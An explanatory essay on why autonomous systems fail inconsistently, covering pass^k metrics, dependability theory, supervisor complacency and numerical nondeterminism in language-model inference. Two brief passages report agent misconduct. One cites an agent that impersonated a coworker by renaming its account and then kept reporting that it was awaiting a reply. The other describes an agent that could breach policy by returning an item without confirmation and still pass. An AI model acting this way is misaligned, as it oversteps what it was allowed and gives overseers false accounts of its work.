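# Consistent responses in autonomous systems: why they matter, how they fail and how they are tested

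## What does it mean for an autonomous system to respond consistently?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses its situation and acts on it without a person approving each action. Examples include self-driving cars, warehouse robots and software agents that change flight bookings for customers. Such a system responds consistently if it gives the required response every time a stimulus calls for one, not just on most occasions or for most versions of the stimulus. People who rely on the system need this consistency because nobody checks its individual steps.

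A delivery robot, for example, carries parcels along pavements and must stop for every person in its path. A stimulus is any input or situation that reaches the robot through its sensors, such as a lamp post, a dog, rain on the camera lens or a person. A stimulus is relevant if the robot's specification, the written statement of what it has to do, requires a particular response to it. Under the stopping rule, a person is a relevant stimulus when in the robot's path but not when on the far side of the street.

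The operating domain, which road-vehicle engineers call the "operational design domain", is the stated range of conditions in which the system has to work. For this robot, it might be the pavements of one town in daylight. BSI's vocabulary entry *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes its definition from the industry standard SAE J3016 and mentions limits of environment, geography, time of day and traffic. The system must also respond properly when it reaches the edge of the domain. Under guidance from the University of York, a self-driving vehicle should detect when the conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state, for instance by handing control back to a human driver. Nightfall is therefore also a relevant stimulus for a robot designed to work in daylight.

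Some authors use "autonomous" more narrowly. *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (Sifakis and Harel, 2023) defines autonomy as an agent's capability to achieve a set of coordinated goals without human intervention while adapting to changes in its environment. On their account, thermostats and lifts are automated rather than autonomous, because they receive digital data and follow fixed control policies. A thermostat reads a number, whereas the robot has to work out from camera images whether there is a person in front of it. Sifakis and Harel list ambiguous and noisy stimuli among the things that make this hard. If the robot fails to detect the person, it may not brake, even if its braking rule is perfect.

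### Four patterns of response

Suppose testers stage a hundred different encounters between a robot and pedestrians, and run each one ten times. The robot is always right if it stops in every run and always wrong if it never stops, a failure the testers would notice quickly.

Two patterns fall between these and cause most of the difficulty. An intermittent failure occurs on some runs but not others, although the input is the same. For example, the robot might stop for a woman with a pushchair on nine runs and fail to stop on the tenth. An input-specific failure recurs on particular inputs while the system handles similar ones correctly. For example, the robot might stop for everybody except people carrying large boxes, for whom it never stops.

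Real systems mix the patterns. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, studied software agents that operate a desktop computer, using a benchmark of everyday computer tasks called OSWorld. They sorted tasks into those an agent solved on every run, on some runs, and on none. One strong agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5, solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36% on all ten. By subtraction, it solved roughly 42% of the tasks on some runs only and 22% never. (Ten runs cannot separate a task the agent has no chance of solving from one it would solve one time in fifty, so the 22% may include some very rare successes.)

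### What an average success rate hides

Two systems can both succeed 90% of the time but fail in different ways. System A succeeds with probability 0.9 on every task, so its failures are intermittent. System B always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails on the rest, so its failures are input-specific. A test that runs each task once and reports the share of successes will give about 90% for both, so it doesn't distinguish them. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of accuracy as the standard score for AI agents in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*.

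Repeating each task separates the two systems, provided the testers choose the right summary. Two are in common use, and their names are confusingly alike. For a task on which each attempt succeeds independently with probability p:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds

pass^k = p^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed

Testers compute either figure task by task and then average over the tasks. With five attempts, the two systems come out as follows.

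| | Average success | pass^5 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.99999 |
| System B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used pass@k for programs that write programs. The measure suits that task because automatic tests can pick the one working answer out of a hundred and discard the rest. It doesn't suit a robot that has to avoid collisions, because stopping on the fifth encounter doesn't undo collisions on the first four. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer-service agents, which should give every customer with the same request the same correct treatment.

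An average alone is not enough to calculate pass^k. For a given average, pass^k is lowest when the system is equally likely to succeed at every task, as in system A, and highest when it always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at the rest, as in system B. An average of 0.90 is therefore compatible with any pass^5 from 0.59 to 0.90. Over three runs per task, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues measured an average success rate of 0.576 and a pass^3 of 0.454 for the GPT-5 agent. Its pass^3 would have been about 0.19 if it had been like A and 0.576 if it had been like B. The measured value is closer to B's, so a good part of the agent's failures came from tasks it kept failing.

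In practice p is unknown, and testers have only a count: c successes in n runs of a task. The estimate of pass^k that Yao and colleagues give is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. In words, it is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain successes only. With nine successes in ten runs and k = 5, it comes to 126/252, or 0.50. The matching estimate for pass@k is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k).

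Putting the observed rate of 0.9 into p^k gives 0.59, but this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average. Suppose a task has a true success rate of one half and is run twice, so that the true pass^2 is 0.25. The shortcut gives 1 if both runs succeed, which happens a quarter of the time, 0.25 if only one succeeds, which happens half the time, and 0 otherwise. These results average 0.375, which is 50% too high, while the combinatorial estimate averages exactly 0.25. Chen and colleagues warn of the same bias in pass@k, where the shortcut gives too low a value. The error is more dangerous for pass^k because it makes the system look more consistent than it is.

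All measures of this kind can rate a system as consistent even if it always fails some tasks. *SEATauBench* (2026), a test of agents in Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^k by the average success rate and treats a result of 1 as consistent performance across runs. With five attempts, system A would score 0.66 and system B would score 1, although B never succeeds on a tenth of its tasks. The ratio measures whether a system gets the same result on repeated runs. That is useful to know, but a system that handles other pedestrians correctly and always fails with those carrying a large box could also score 1, and those pedestrians would not call it consistent.

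### Determinism, robustness and method

A system is deterministic if the same input and internal state always produce exactly the same output. Deterministic behaviour is repeatable but not necessarily right, so system B could be fully deterministic. A system can also be consistent without being deterministic. If a rule requires the robot to stop at least one metre from a pedestrian, it can stop two metres away on one run and slightly further away on the next, and both runs satisfy the rule.

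Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested how much determinism helps by removing the randomness from how their agents choose words and actions. The share of tasks solved on all three runs (pass^3) fell from 22% to 17% for one small open model, from the Qwen family, and rose from about 13% to 18% for another, OpenCUA. For both models, pass^3 stayed well below the average success rate, so outcomes still differed between runs. Something other than the random choice of words must have caused the remaining variation.

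Robustness means keeping the right response when the input or surroundings change in ways that should not matter, such as the colour of a pedestrian's coat. It overlaps with consistency, and an input-specific failure is often a failure of robustness. But a system can respond inconsistently even when such changes do not affect its performance. System A's success rate is 0.9 under all conditions, so comparing coats would show no difference, even though it hits one pedestrian in ten.

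A system can respond consistently without using the same method each time, but only if its specification permits each method it uses. The robot may brake early and gently or late and firmly. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer, so the conversation can take many courses. An agent passes if the company's database ends in the one correct state and the customer has received the necessary information. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could therefore return an item without the customer's explicit confirmation, in breach of the company's policy, and still pass.

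### Why "every relevant stimulus" depends on a specification

Somebody has to decide which situations call for which responses, and write it down, because no stimulus is relevant in itself. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, note that deciding whether a program has failed typically requires a specification complete enough to judge its output for every possible demand. It is hard to see how anyone could write such a specification for an autonomous system operating on a public pavement.

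Suppose the robot's designers wrote "stop for any person standing or walking in the path", and the robot drives into a man who has slipped and is lying on the ground. This doesn't violate the specification. The testers drew their cases from the same document and staged no encounters with people lying down, so the robot may have passed every test.

Dependability engineering, the branch of computing concerned with whether people can justifiably trust a system's service, has a settled answer to this puzzle. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, define failure as a departure from what people intend the system to do, not from the written description of that function. The collision is therefore a failure, and the fault lies in the specification, which omitted a case. They add that people may recognise such a failure only afterwards,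 from its consequences, and may dispute whether it was one. The designers could have written "stop for anything", which would have reduced missed responses but increased false alarms, such as halting for blowing leaves.

Vague specifications, like incomplete ones, can make a software agent inconsistent, because it may follow one reasonable reading of an instruction on one run and another on the next. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the OSWorld instructions to spell out what counted as success, the GPT-5 agent's pass^3 rose from 0.454 to 0.576. Unclear instructions had therefore caused part of the agent's apparent unreliability. The gain is probably larger than ordinary users would see, because the researchers wrote the clearer versions using the scoring scripts, which ordinary users don't have.

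### Faults, errors and failures

The taxonomy of Avižienis and colleagues also distinguishes between failures, errors and faults, which people tend to conflate in everyday speech. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or supposed cause of an error. For the robot that never stops for people with large boxes, the fault might be a gap in its training images. The error is an internal list of nearby objects that includes the box but not the person. The failure occurs when the robot does not stop. If the pedestrian happens to step aside first, there is an error but no failure, so the fault goes unnoticed and lies dormant until the robot next encounters someone with a large box.

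"Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing" divides dependability into availability (readiness for correct service), reliability (continuity of correct service), safety (absence of catastrophic consequences), integrity and maintainability. Consistency is closest to reliability. It differs from safety because a delivery robot that never leaves the depot harms nobody but fails to do its job. The paper uses "consistent failures" in a different sense, to mean failures that all of a system's users perceive identically.

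Avižienis and colleagues draw a more useful distinction here, between solid faults, which engineers can trigger again at will, and elusive faults, which they cannot trigger systematically. Elusive faults and passing physical disturbances together make up the class of intermittent faults. Running the same computation again, or on an identical second computer, can rescue a system with an elusive fault, such as system A, but it does not help one with a solid fault, such as system B, because every copy fails in the same way. Avižienis and colleagues say that designers then need separately designed versions.

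The line between intermittent and input-specific failures is not always clear. Elusive faults often depend on a rare combination of outside requests and the system's internal state. Littlewood and colleagues point out that whether software fails can depend on values stored from earlier sensor readings as well as on the current ones, so they treat the whole course of an event as a single input. A robot that misses the woman with the pushchair one time in ten may turn out to miss her whenever a van passed two seconds before. When the input is described fully enough, some intermittent failures turn out to be input-specific, and engineers can then look for the cause.

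### Probability of failure on demand

Engineers state the reliability of a function that a system performs only when needed as a probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the system fails when a demand arrives. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, contrasts this with continuous tasks such as flight control, where reliability is naturally measured in failures per hour. Stopping for a person is an on-demand function, and each stimulus that should make the system stop is a demand.

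The probability of failure on demand depends on a profile, which gives the probability of each possible demand, and a failure set, which contains the demands on which the system fails. It is the sum of the profile's probabilities over the failure set. If the system fails only sometimes on a given demand, as A does, that demand's probability is multiplied by the chance that the system fails on it.

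Littlewood and colleagues argue that probability can describe even a program like B, which fails every time on certain inputs and never on others. B's response to each input is fixed, but nobody can predict when the next input that makes it fail will arrive, so its failures in use are as random as those of a worn-out component. If one encounter is drawn at random and repeated five times, A has a 59% chance of no failures and B has a 90% chance. Over five randomly drawn encounters with different people, both have a 59% chance. On the street, A and B are equally dangerous as long as the mix of pedestrians matches the mix of test tasks.

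The acceptable failure rate depends on what the system is used for. The software-based protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. The regulator later accepted one failure in 1,000 after a study showed that the risk would still be tolerable. Systems A and B fail once in ten demands, which is 100 times the rate the regulator accepted.

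Littlewood stresses that any such figure applies to a system in a particular environment, and A and B differ again here. Suppose B is the robot that fails for people with large boxes, and a tenth of the pedestrians it meets carry them. Its probability of failure on demand is 0.1. On a street beside a parcel depot, where three in ten pedestrians carry such boxes, the same software would have a probability of 0.3, while system A's would stay at 0.1 on either street.

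## Why does it matter that the right response comes every time?

Many tasks need a long run of correct steps, so even a small failure rate per step can make the whole task likely to fail. If each step succeeds with probability 0.99, independently of the others, a 100-step task succeeds with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance of success falls below one half at 69 steps. To finish 90% of 100-step tasks, a system must fail on no more than about one step in 950.

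The same arithmetic applies to separate encounters. Suppose a delivery robot has to stop for people 200 times a day and fails once in 1,000 times. It has an 82% chance of getting through a day without a failure, but only about a 1 in 400 chance of getting through a 30-day month without one.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) extends this reasoning to software agents and measures each task by the time a human would need. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that time, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent that completes 80% of one-hour tasks would then complete 64% of two-hour tasks. The author calls the evidence for a constant failure rate merely suggestive.

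Failures are often not independent, which can greatly change how many tasks an agent finishes. Suppose an agent fails at every step of 1% of its tasks and never fails on the other 99%. Its success rate per step is still 99%, but it finishes 99% of its 100-step tasks instead of the 37% it would finish if failures were independent.

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) compares the independence assumption with real results. The researchers gave 19 language models jobs that involve sending requests to web services, first as single subtasks and then as chains of up to 20. The models passed 93% of the single subtasks and 74% of the 20-subtask chains, or 61% counting the chains that no model passed. Success on the long chains was 33 percentage points higher than multiplying the subtask pass rates would predict. Part of this gap arises because the grader checks only the final answer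 and the earlier results it depends on, so an agent can pass a chain of 20 without completing 20 separate subtasks.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, treats the assumption that errors compound independently as a useful baseline, not a confirmed law. It suggests that runs tend to go either well or completely wrong. The 37% figure therefore illustrates the risk of long tasks but is a poor forecast for any particular agent.

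### Dividing work with a machine that fails

People who work alongside a machine can make up for its failures if they know when to expect them. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied this in *Beyond Accuracy* (2019) with an online game in which players judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. For each object, a player could accept an AI's advice or press a button to get the right answer. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing.

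With these payoffs, a player can earn more if Marvin's failures are predictable. Suppose Marvin is right 90% of the time. If it can fail on any object, like system A from the previous section, a player who always accepts its advice earns an average of 2 cents per object. If it always fails on the same tenth of the objects, like system B, a player who has learned which ones they are can press the button for those and earn an average of 3.6 cents. At 75% accuracy, the player who knows where B fails still averages 3 cents per object, while always accepting A's advice loses money on average.

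The experiment also tested whether people can learn the pattern. Bansal and colleagues recruited 25 workers for each version of the game and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless players. When Marvin was wrong only on objects that fitted a simple rule, such as small circles, the share of players making the best choice rose towards 100%. In another version, Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that did not. The share making the best choice then stayed close to 50%, although it was still profitable to accept Marvin's advice on objects that did not fit the rule. Scores also fell when the rule became more complicated, so a fixed pattern of failure helps only if people can work out what it is. A robot's owner could easily learn that it fails for people with large boxes, but would find it much harder to spot a failure that depends on whether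 a van passed two seconds earlier.

People seem to care less about whether a machine's errors resemble human ones than about how many it makes. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 American adults saw an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, each worth 50 cents if the tool succeeded. Bids averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Errors on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than errors on hard ones.

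The bids also changed surprisingly little. Going by the success rates alone, an attempt with a tool that succeeds 90% of the time is worth 45 cents, and an attempt with one that succeeds half the time is worth 25 cents. But participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so some may have doubted themselves rather than the tool.

### Monitoring a system that is usually right

Rabanser and colleagues argue that a coding assistant can be less reliable than an agent whose output takes effect directly, because a person who reviews every result can stop mistakes before they take effect. This protection depends largely on how many failures the reviewer catches.

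Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people complete four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high, while for others the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing malfunctions it missed than people with the switching routine. The difference disappeared when watching for malfunctions was their only task.

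Steady behaviour can therefore make supervisors less alert. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of research on the problem, reports that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that practice alone does not overcome it. This loss of alertness can cancel out an improvement in reliability. Suppose a system fails on 10% of demands and its supervisor catches 80% of the failures, so 2% of demands end in an uncaught failure. If engineers cut the failure rate to 4% but the supervisor relaxes and catches only 40% of the failures, that figure rises to 2.4%.

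People who supervise AI agents have similar trouble. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the available checks did not reveal. The instructions had warned that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code, but participants found and fixed only 28 of 71 defects (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Experienced programmers did better, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

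In two other tasks, the checks failed visibly, which seemed to make participants more careful for a short time. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the very next task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These samples are small, and overall catch rates were almost the same before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%). The low overall rate is the firmer result. It is consistent with *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), which describes how experienced developers tend to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Having a human reviewer is therefore a weak reason to accept an inconsistent agent unless the agent's failures are easy to see.

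### One fault in every copy

A thousand human couriers rarely make the same mistake on the same day, but a thousand delivery robots running the same program could. Suppose a city introduces a new type of barrier at roadworks. If each robot has an independent 1% chance of misreading the barrier, about ten will do so. If there is instead a 1% chance that the shared program misreads it, either all the robots will fail or none will. The expected number of failures is ten in both cases, but a city can deal with ten stranded robots far more easily than with a thousand. Waymo had a problem that recurred across its fleet when its robotaxis drove past stopped school buses.

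A team usually judges better than its individual members because their separate mistakes partly cancel out. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026) warns that a systematically flawed AI shared by a team can lead many operators into the same error, so that the team loses this advantage.

Sharing has benefits too. A thousand robots run into a rare situation about a thousand times sooner than one robot would, and engineers can correct all of them with a single update. But somebody must first notice the failure and find its cause. This is easier for an input-specific failure, which engineers can reproduce, than for an intermittent one.

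### When trying again helps

Retrying can raise system A's success rate but not system B's. With up to two attempts, A's rate rises from 90% to 99%, and with up to three it reaches 99.9%.

Even system A gains this much only if somebody notices each failure and can undo its effects. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that somebody notices a failure and can undo it. With one retry, the chance of success is

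p + (1 − p) × d × p

With p = 0.9 and d = 1, this gives 0.99. If people notice failures only as often as participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues found hidden defects, and can undo every failure they notice, d is 0.39 and the result falls to about 0.935, so most of the benefit is lost.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. The sample excludes runs that recovered, so it makes agents look worse than they are. The classifications also came from a language model, although its placement of the errors was broadly compatible with earlier human labels for many of the runs.

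Restoring the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. These faults resemble input-specific failures, and retrying without changing the plan does not remove them.

Effects outside the agent are even harder to reverse. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a coworker called Alex Turner for information. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the account's name back.

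Conventional payment software can attach a unique key to each request, so that the receiving service ignores duplicates. An agent writes a new request each time it tries, so the request may not match the old key and the customer may pay twice. If a robot hits somebody, trying again cannot undo the collision. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) points out that users may regain control only after an agent has begun or completed a consequential action.

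### The cost of responding every time

A robot can look more than once before it acts, but this involves a compromise. Suppose a detector handles one million encounters, of which 100 contain a real hazard. It detects 99% of hazards and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of harmless encounters. On average, it detects 99 hazards, misses one and raises about 1,000 false alarms. Only about 9% of its alarms are real, despite its low error rates, because harmless encounters far outnumber hazards.

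Engineers can reduce the false alarms by requiring a second detection before the robot stops. If the two looks are independent, this leaves about one false alarm but doubles the misses. They could instead have the robot stop if either look finds a hazard, or add a third look and require two detections out of three.

| Rule for stopping | Hazards detected | Hazards missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
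| One look | 99 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Both of two looks | 98 | 2 | 1 |
| Either of two looks | 99.99 | 0.01 | 2,000 |
| Two of three looks | 99.97 | 0.03 | 3 |

The two-out-of-three rule appears best in the table, but it takes time. A car travelling at 50 km/h with a camera that takes ten pictures a second covers almost three metres between the first look and the third. The figures also depend heavily on the looks being independent. Pictures taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a detector that misses somebody in one will probably miss the same person in the next. If every look gives the same answer, all four rules perform like the first.

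Whether extra false alarms are worth accepting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Moving from one look to "either of two" avoids about one miss for every 1,000 additional false alarms. This is worthwhile if a missed hazard is more than about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. That is almost certainly true for a slow robot that loses a few seconds whenever it stops, but it may not be for a car that brakes hard on a motorway, since the driver behind could run into it.

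### Reasons to tolerate inconsistency

Some work benefits from variation. In *New Paper*, a blog post about their research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that a creative writing assistant that produces the same story every time is terrible at its job. In the appendix to their paper, Rabanser and colleagues respond that users can weight each of their measures differently, or leave any of them out, depending on the application.

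That is sensible but a little too permissive, because a developer could leave out whichever measure makes its product look bad. It would be better to set the required responses in the specification before testing. For example, a writing assistant might be free to invent a different plot each time but still have to write in the language the user asked for. The objection therefore applies only to measures that reward identical outputs.

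Humans are inconsistent too. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, 16 of the 36 participants caught one hidden defect and missed the other. It would be unreasonable to reject a robot that fails to stop once in 10,000 encounters in favour of couriers who fail once in 1,000. People may also hold machines to a stricter standard than humans, since Anthis and colleagues cite earlier research in which people judged a simple algorithm's mistakes more harshly than a human adviser's.

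However, the comparison has to cover the same encounters and consider more than the average failure rate. Human couriers don't all run the same program, so a single fault is less likely to affect all of them at once. They can also often see that something has gone wrong and call for help. A robot with a slightly lower failure rate could still be the worse choice if its failures happened together or went unnoticed. Human inconsistency is a good reason not to demand perfection from machines, but we still need to know how their failures are distributed.

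Rabanser and colleagues argue for measuring consistency separately from accuracy because current agents are far from perfect, and two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. The hardest objection to dismiss is that better systems will solve the problem by themselves, since an agent that is always right is also always consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent, but they expect agents to remain imperfect and to keep differing in how they fail, because researchers design harder tests as agents improve.

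The first part of the reply is convincing. The 19 models that Wan and colleagues tested differed much more in consistency than in best performance. The share of tasks they solved at least once in five attempts varied by only seven percentage points, but the share they solved all five times varied by 44 points. According to the blog post, nearly two years of rapid progress in accuracy also brought only modest gains in reliability.

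The argument about harder tests is weaker. Rebooking a flight does not get harder each year, even though researchers can always invent a harder benchmark. An agent could become so accurate at rebooking flights that the pattern of its remaining failures would matter little. At an average success rate of 99.9%, the probability of five successes in a row is 99.5% for a system like A and 99.9% for one like B.

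How accurate a system must be depends on how many times it has to respond correctly. In the blog post, Rabanser and colleagues estimate that high-stakes autonomous work needs a success rate between 99.9% and 99.999% before unpredictable failures stop being a concern, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach it. If failures are independent, a task that requires 1,000 correct steps succeeds 37% of the time at 99.9% per step and 99% of the time at 99.999%.

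## Why can the same input get different responses?

If a system responds differently to the same input, something else must have differed between the runs. It may have been a random number, the order in which a computer added figures, the arrival time of a message or the memory of an earlier encounter. Testers who record only the input cannot see these differences, so the failures look random.

### Random choice of words

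A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software that runs it turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

Here s_i is the score of token i, and T is a setting called the temperature. The software then draws the next token at random with these probabilities. Suppose an agent handling a complaint has only two possible next tokens, "refund" with a score of 2 and "escalate" with a score of 1. It chooses "refund" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. At temperature zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score.

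A longer text is more likely to contain an unusual choice, just as a longer task is more likely to include a failed step. Most unusual choices are harmless, but one may determine which button an agent presses.

Setting the temperature to zero can make an agent perform worse without making its scores more consistent. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents 60,000 times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. With a simple set of tools, an agent built on the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. Another model, Devstral-2, solved about 64% at both settings. Overall scores varied between runs at least as much at temperature zero as at the recommended temperatures.

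### Rounding and server load

Horace He explains where much of the remaining variation comes from in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Computers store most numbers with a fixed count of significant digits. With three digits, 1230 + 23.4 gives 1250, because there is no room for the rest of 1253.4. The order of addition then affects the result:

(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0

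0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to change 10^20, so it is lost before the subtraction. Horace He added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, although the exact total was zero.

Horace He repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got exactly the same answer every time. He shows that a popular explanation for varying responses is mostly wrong for language models. The explanation is that the chip's many processors finish in an unpredictable order, so the chip adds their results in a different order each time.

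A server processes requests together in groups called batches, and the batch can differ each time the same input is sent. To keep the chip busy, the software splits up its sums differently for small and large batches, which changes the order of addition. An answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. The same batch always gives the same results, but a user cannot see or control which other requests are in it.

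To measure the effect, He sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large Qwen model at temperature zero. The model produced 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Rounding errors are tiny, so they can change the chosen token only when two tokens have almost equal scores, but this can happen many times in a long answer.

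Batch-invariant computation fixes this by adding the numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. To combine 1,000 entries, ordinary software might divide them into four parts of 250 when it needs four parts to keep the chip busy, and into a different number of parts at other times. Batch-invariant software always uses a fixed size, such as 256, which gives three parts of 256 and a last one of 232. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical. But it was slower in a separate test on a smaller model, where 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with the faster of two batch-invariant versions.

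The differences can return when a model moves to other hardware. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, and found that temperature zero did not guarantee the same output across them. Storing numbers in 32 bits instead of 16 greatly reduced the differences, because smaller rounding errors are less likely to change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks.

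Both descriptions of Feynman's birthplace are correct, so the eight unusual answers were not failures. Identical text matters more when an agent acts on what it has written, because a harmless difference in wording may lead to different actions.

### Messages that arrive in a different order

Robots have a similar problem with timing. Many of them use ROS 2, a software framework in which separate components send each other messages. A component runs a function, called a callback, when a message of the right type arrives.

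*Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (Teper, Lin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with four components. Component A sends messages to B and C, which each do some work and send a result to D. Which result reaches D first depends on how long each computation takes and on network delays. In a delivery robot, B might report the robot's speed and C a pedestrian's position. If D recalculates the braking distance whenever a position arrives, it uses the new speed on some runs and the old one on others.

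In Autoware.Auto, an open-source system for self-driving cars, a component could receive a velocity signal that did not match the car's direction, according to earlier work cited by Teper and colleagues. *Maxwait* (2026) traces the problem to the design of such frameworks, which define no order for messages that a component receives on different channels. It adds that some applications work well without a defined order, although they are more complicated to test.

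The order can change between machines as well as between runs. Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Behavior, Out of Order* that this makes faults hard to reproduce. A robot might pass every test on a developer's fast computer and then fail on its own slower one.

Engineers can detect this variation by comparing runs. In a test system from *RSLCPP* (2026), every component keeps a number and updates it each time the component runs a callback. The new number depends on the old one, the callback, the time and any input data, so two runs that end with different numbers must have differed in order, timing or data.

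They can also remove it from much of the software. Teper and colleagues run ROS 2 programs under Lingua Franca, a language that gives each message a logical timestamp and processes messages in timestamp order. B's and C's results then carry the same timestamp, and D always handles them in an order fixed in advance. On a reference version of Autoware, the callbacks ran in the same order every time. The method doesn't work when several components send messages on one channel, because the receiver cannot identify which component sent each message.

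### Noise near a threshold

Even when the order of messages is fixed, their contents can vary. A camera's pictures of the same scene differ because light levels flicker and the sensor adds small random errors. So when testers repeat an encounter, the system gets a slightly different input each time.

This usually does no harm. Suppose a robot stops when its detector is at least 50% confident that there is a person ahead, and camera noise shifts that confidence by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The chance of missing a person then depends on how far the average confidence is above the 50% threshold.

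| Average confidence | Chance of a miss |
|---|---|
| 90% | practically zero |
| 60% | 2.3% |
| 52% | 34% |

The same amount of noise doesn't affect whether the robot stops for the first pedestrian, but it makes stopping for the third a matter of chance. The second pedestrian is the difficult case for testers, because a robot that misses someone 2.3% of the time still has a 79% chance of stopping in all ten test runs.

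A system that sorts objects into several classes may keep changing its classification of an object that lies near the threshold between two classes. The software of an Uber test car did this with a pedestrian before a fatal crash in 2018.

### What earlier inputs leave behind

A system with a memory can respond differently to the same stimulus because of what came before it. For a language model, this memory is the context, the text it receives each time it writes something. In the coding experiments of Bjarnason and colleagues, the context held every earlier message, including the model's own reasoning and the output of every tool. So two customers who type the same request may give an agent quite different inputs if one has been chatting with it for an hour.

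Agents also leave traces outside the model, such as open files, changed settings and half-finished orders. Clearing the context does not remove them.

Benchmarks generally exclude these effects by starting every run from the same state. That makes the runs comparable, but a user's computer doesn't reset between tasks, so an agent may vary more in use than in a test.

### How one early difference grows

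Small differences between an agent's runs grow into large ones because each step adds text to the context the model uses to choose the next step. Suppose a coding agent begins by searching for an error message on one run and by opening a test file on another. The contexts now differ, so the model is likely to choose different second steps, which make the contexts differ further. Bjarnason and colleagues compared runs token by token and found that they often diverged within the first few per cent of the text and then followed different strategies.

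Averages over many tasks hide most of this variation. With a fuller set of tools, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the problems on average, and its overall score had a standard deviation of only 1.5 percentage points between runs. But it solved 52.9% of the problems at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% on all five, so its results were mixed on about 37% of the problems. The overall score varied little between runs because gains on some problems cancelled out losses on others.

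Early differences between runs don't always grow. A robot that measures its distance from a pedestrian ten times a second can correct a bad first reading with the next one. But a coding agent that misunderstands a bug in its first minute may keep relying on what it wrote then, unless a failed test or a fresh look at the code makes it reconsider.

### What the OSWorld experiments can attribute

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried to separate several of these causes in the desktop agents described earlier. They removed the randomness from some agents, changed the look of the desktop for others and rewrote the instructions, running each task three times under each condition.

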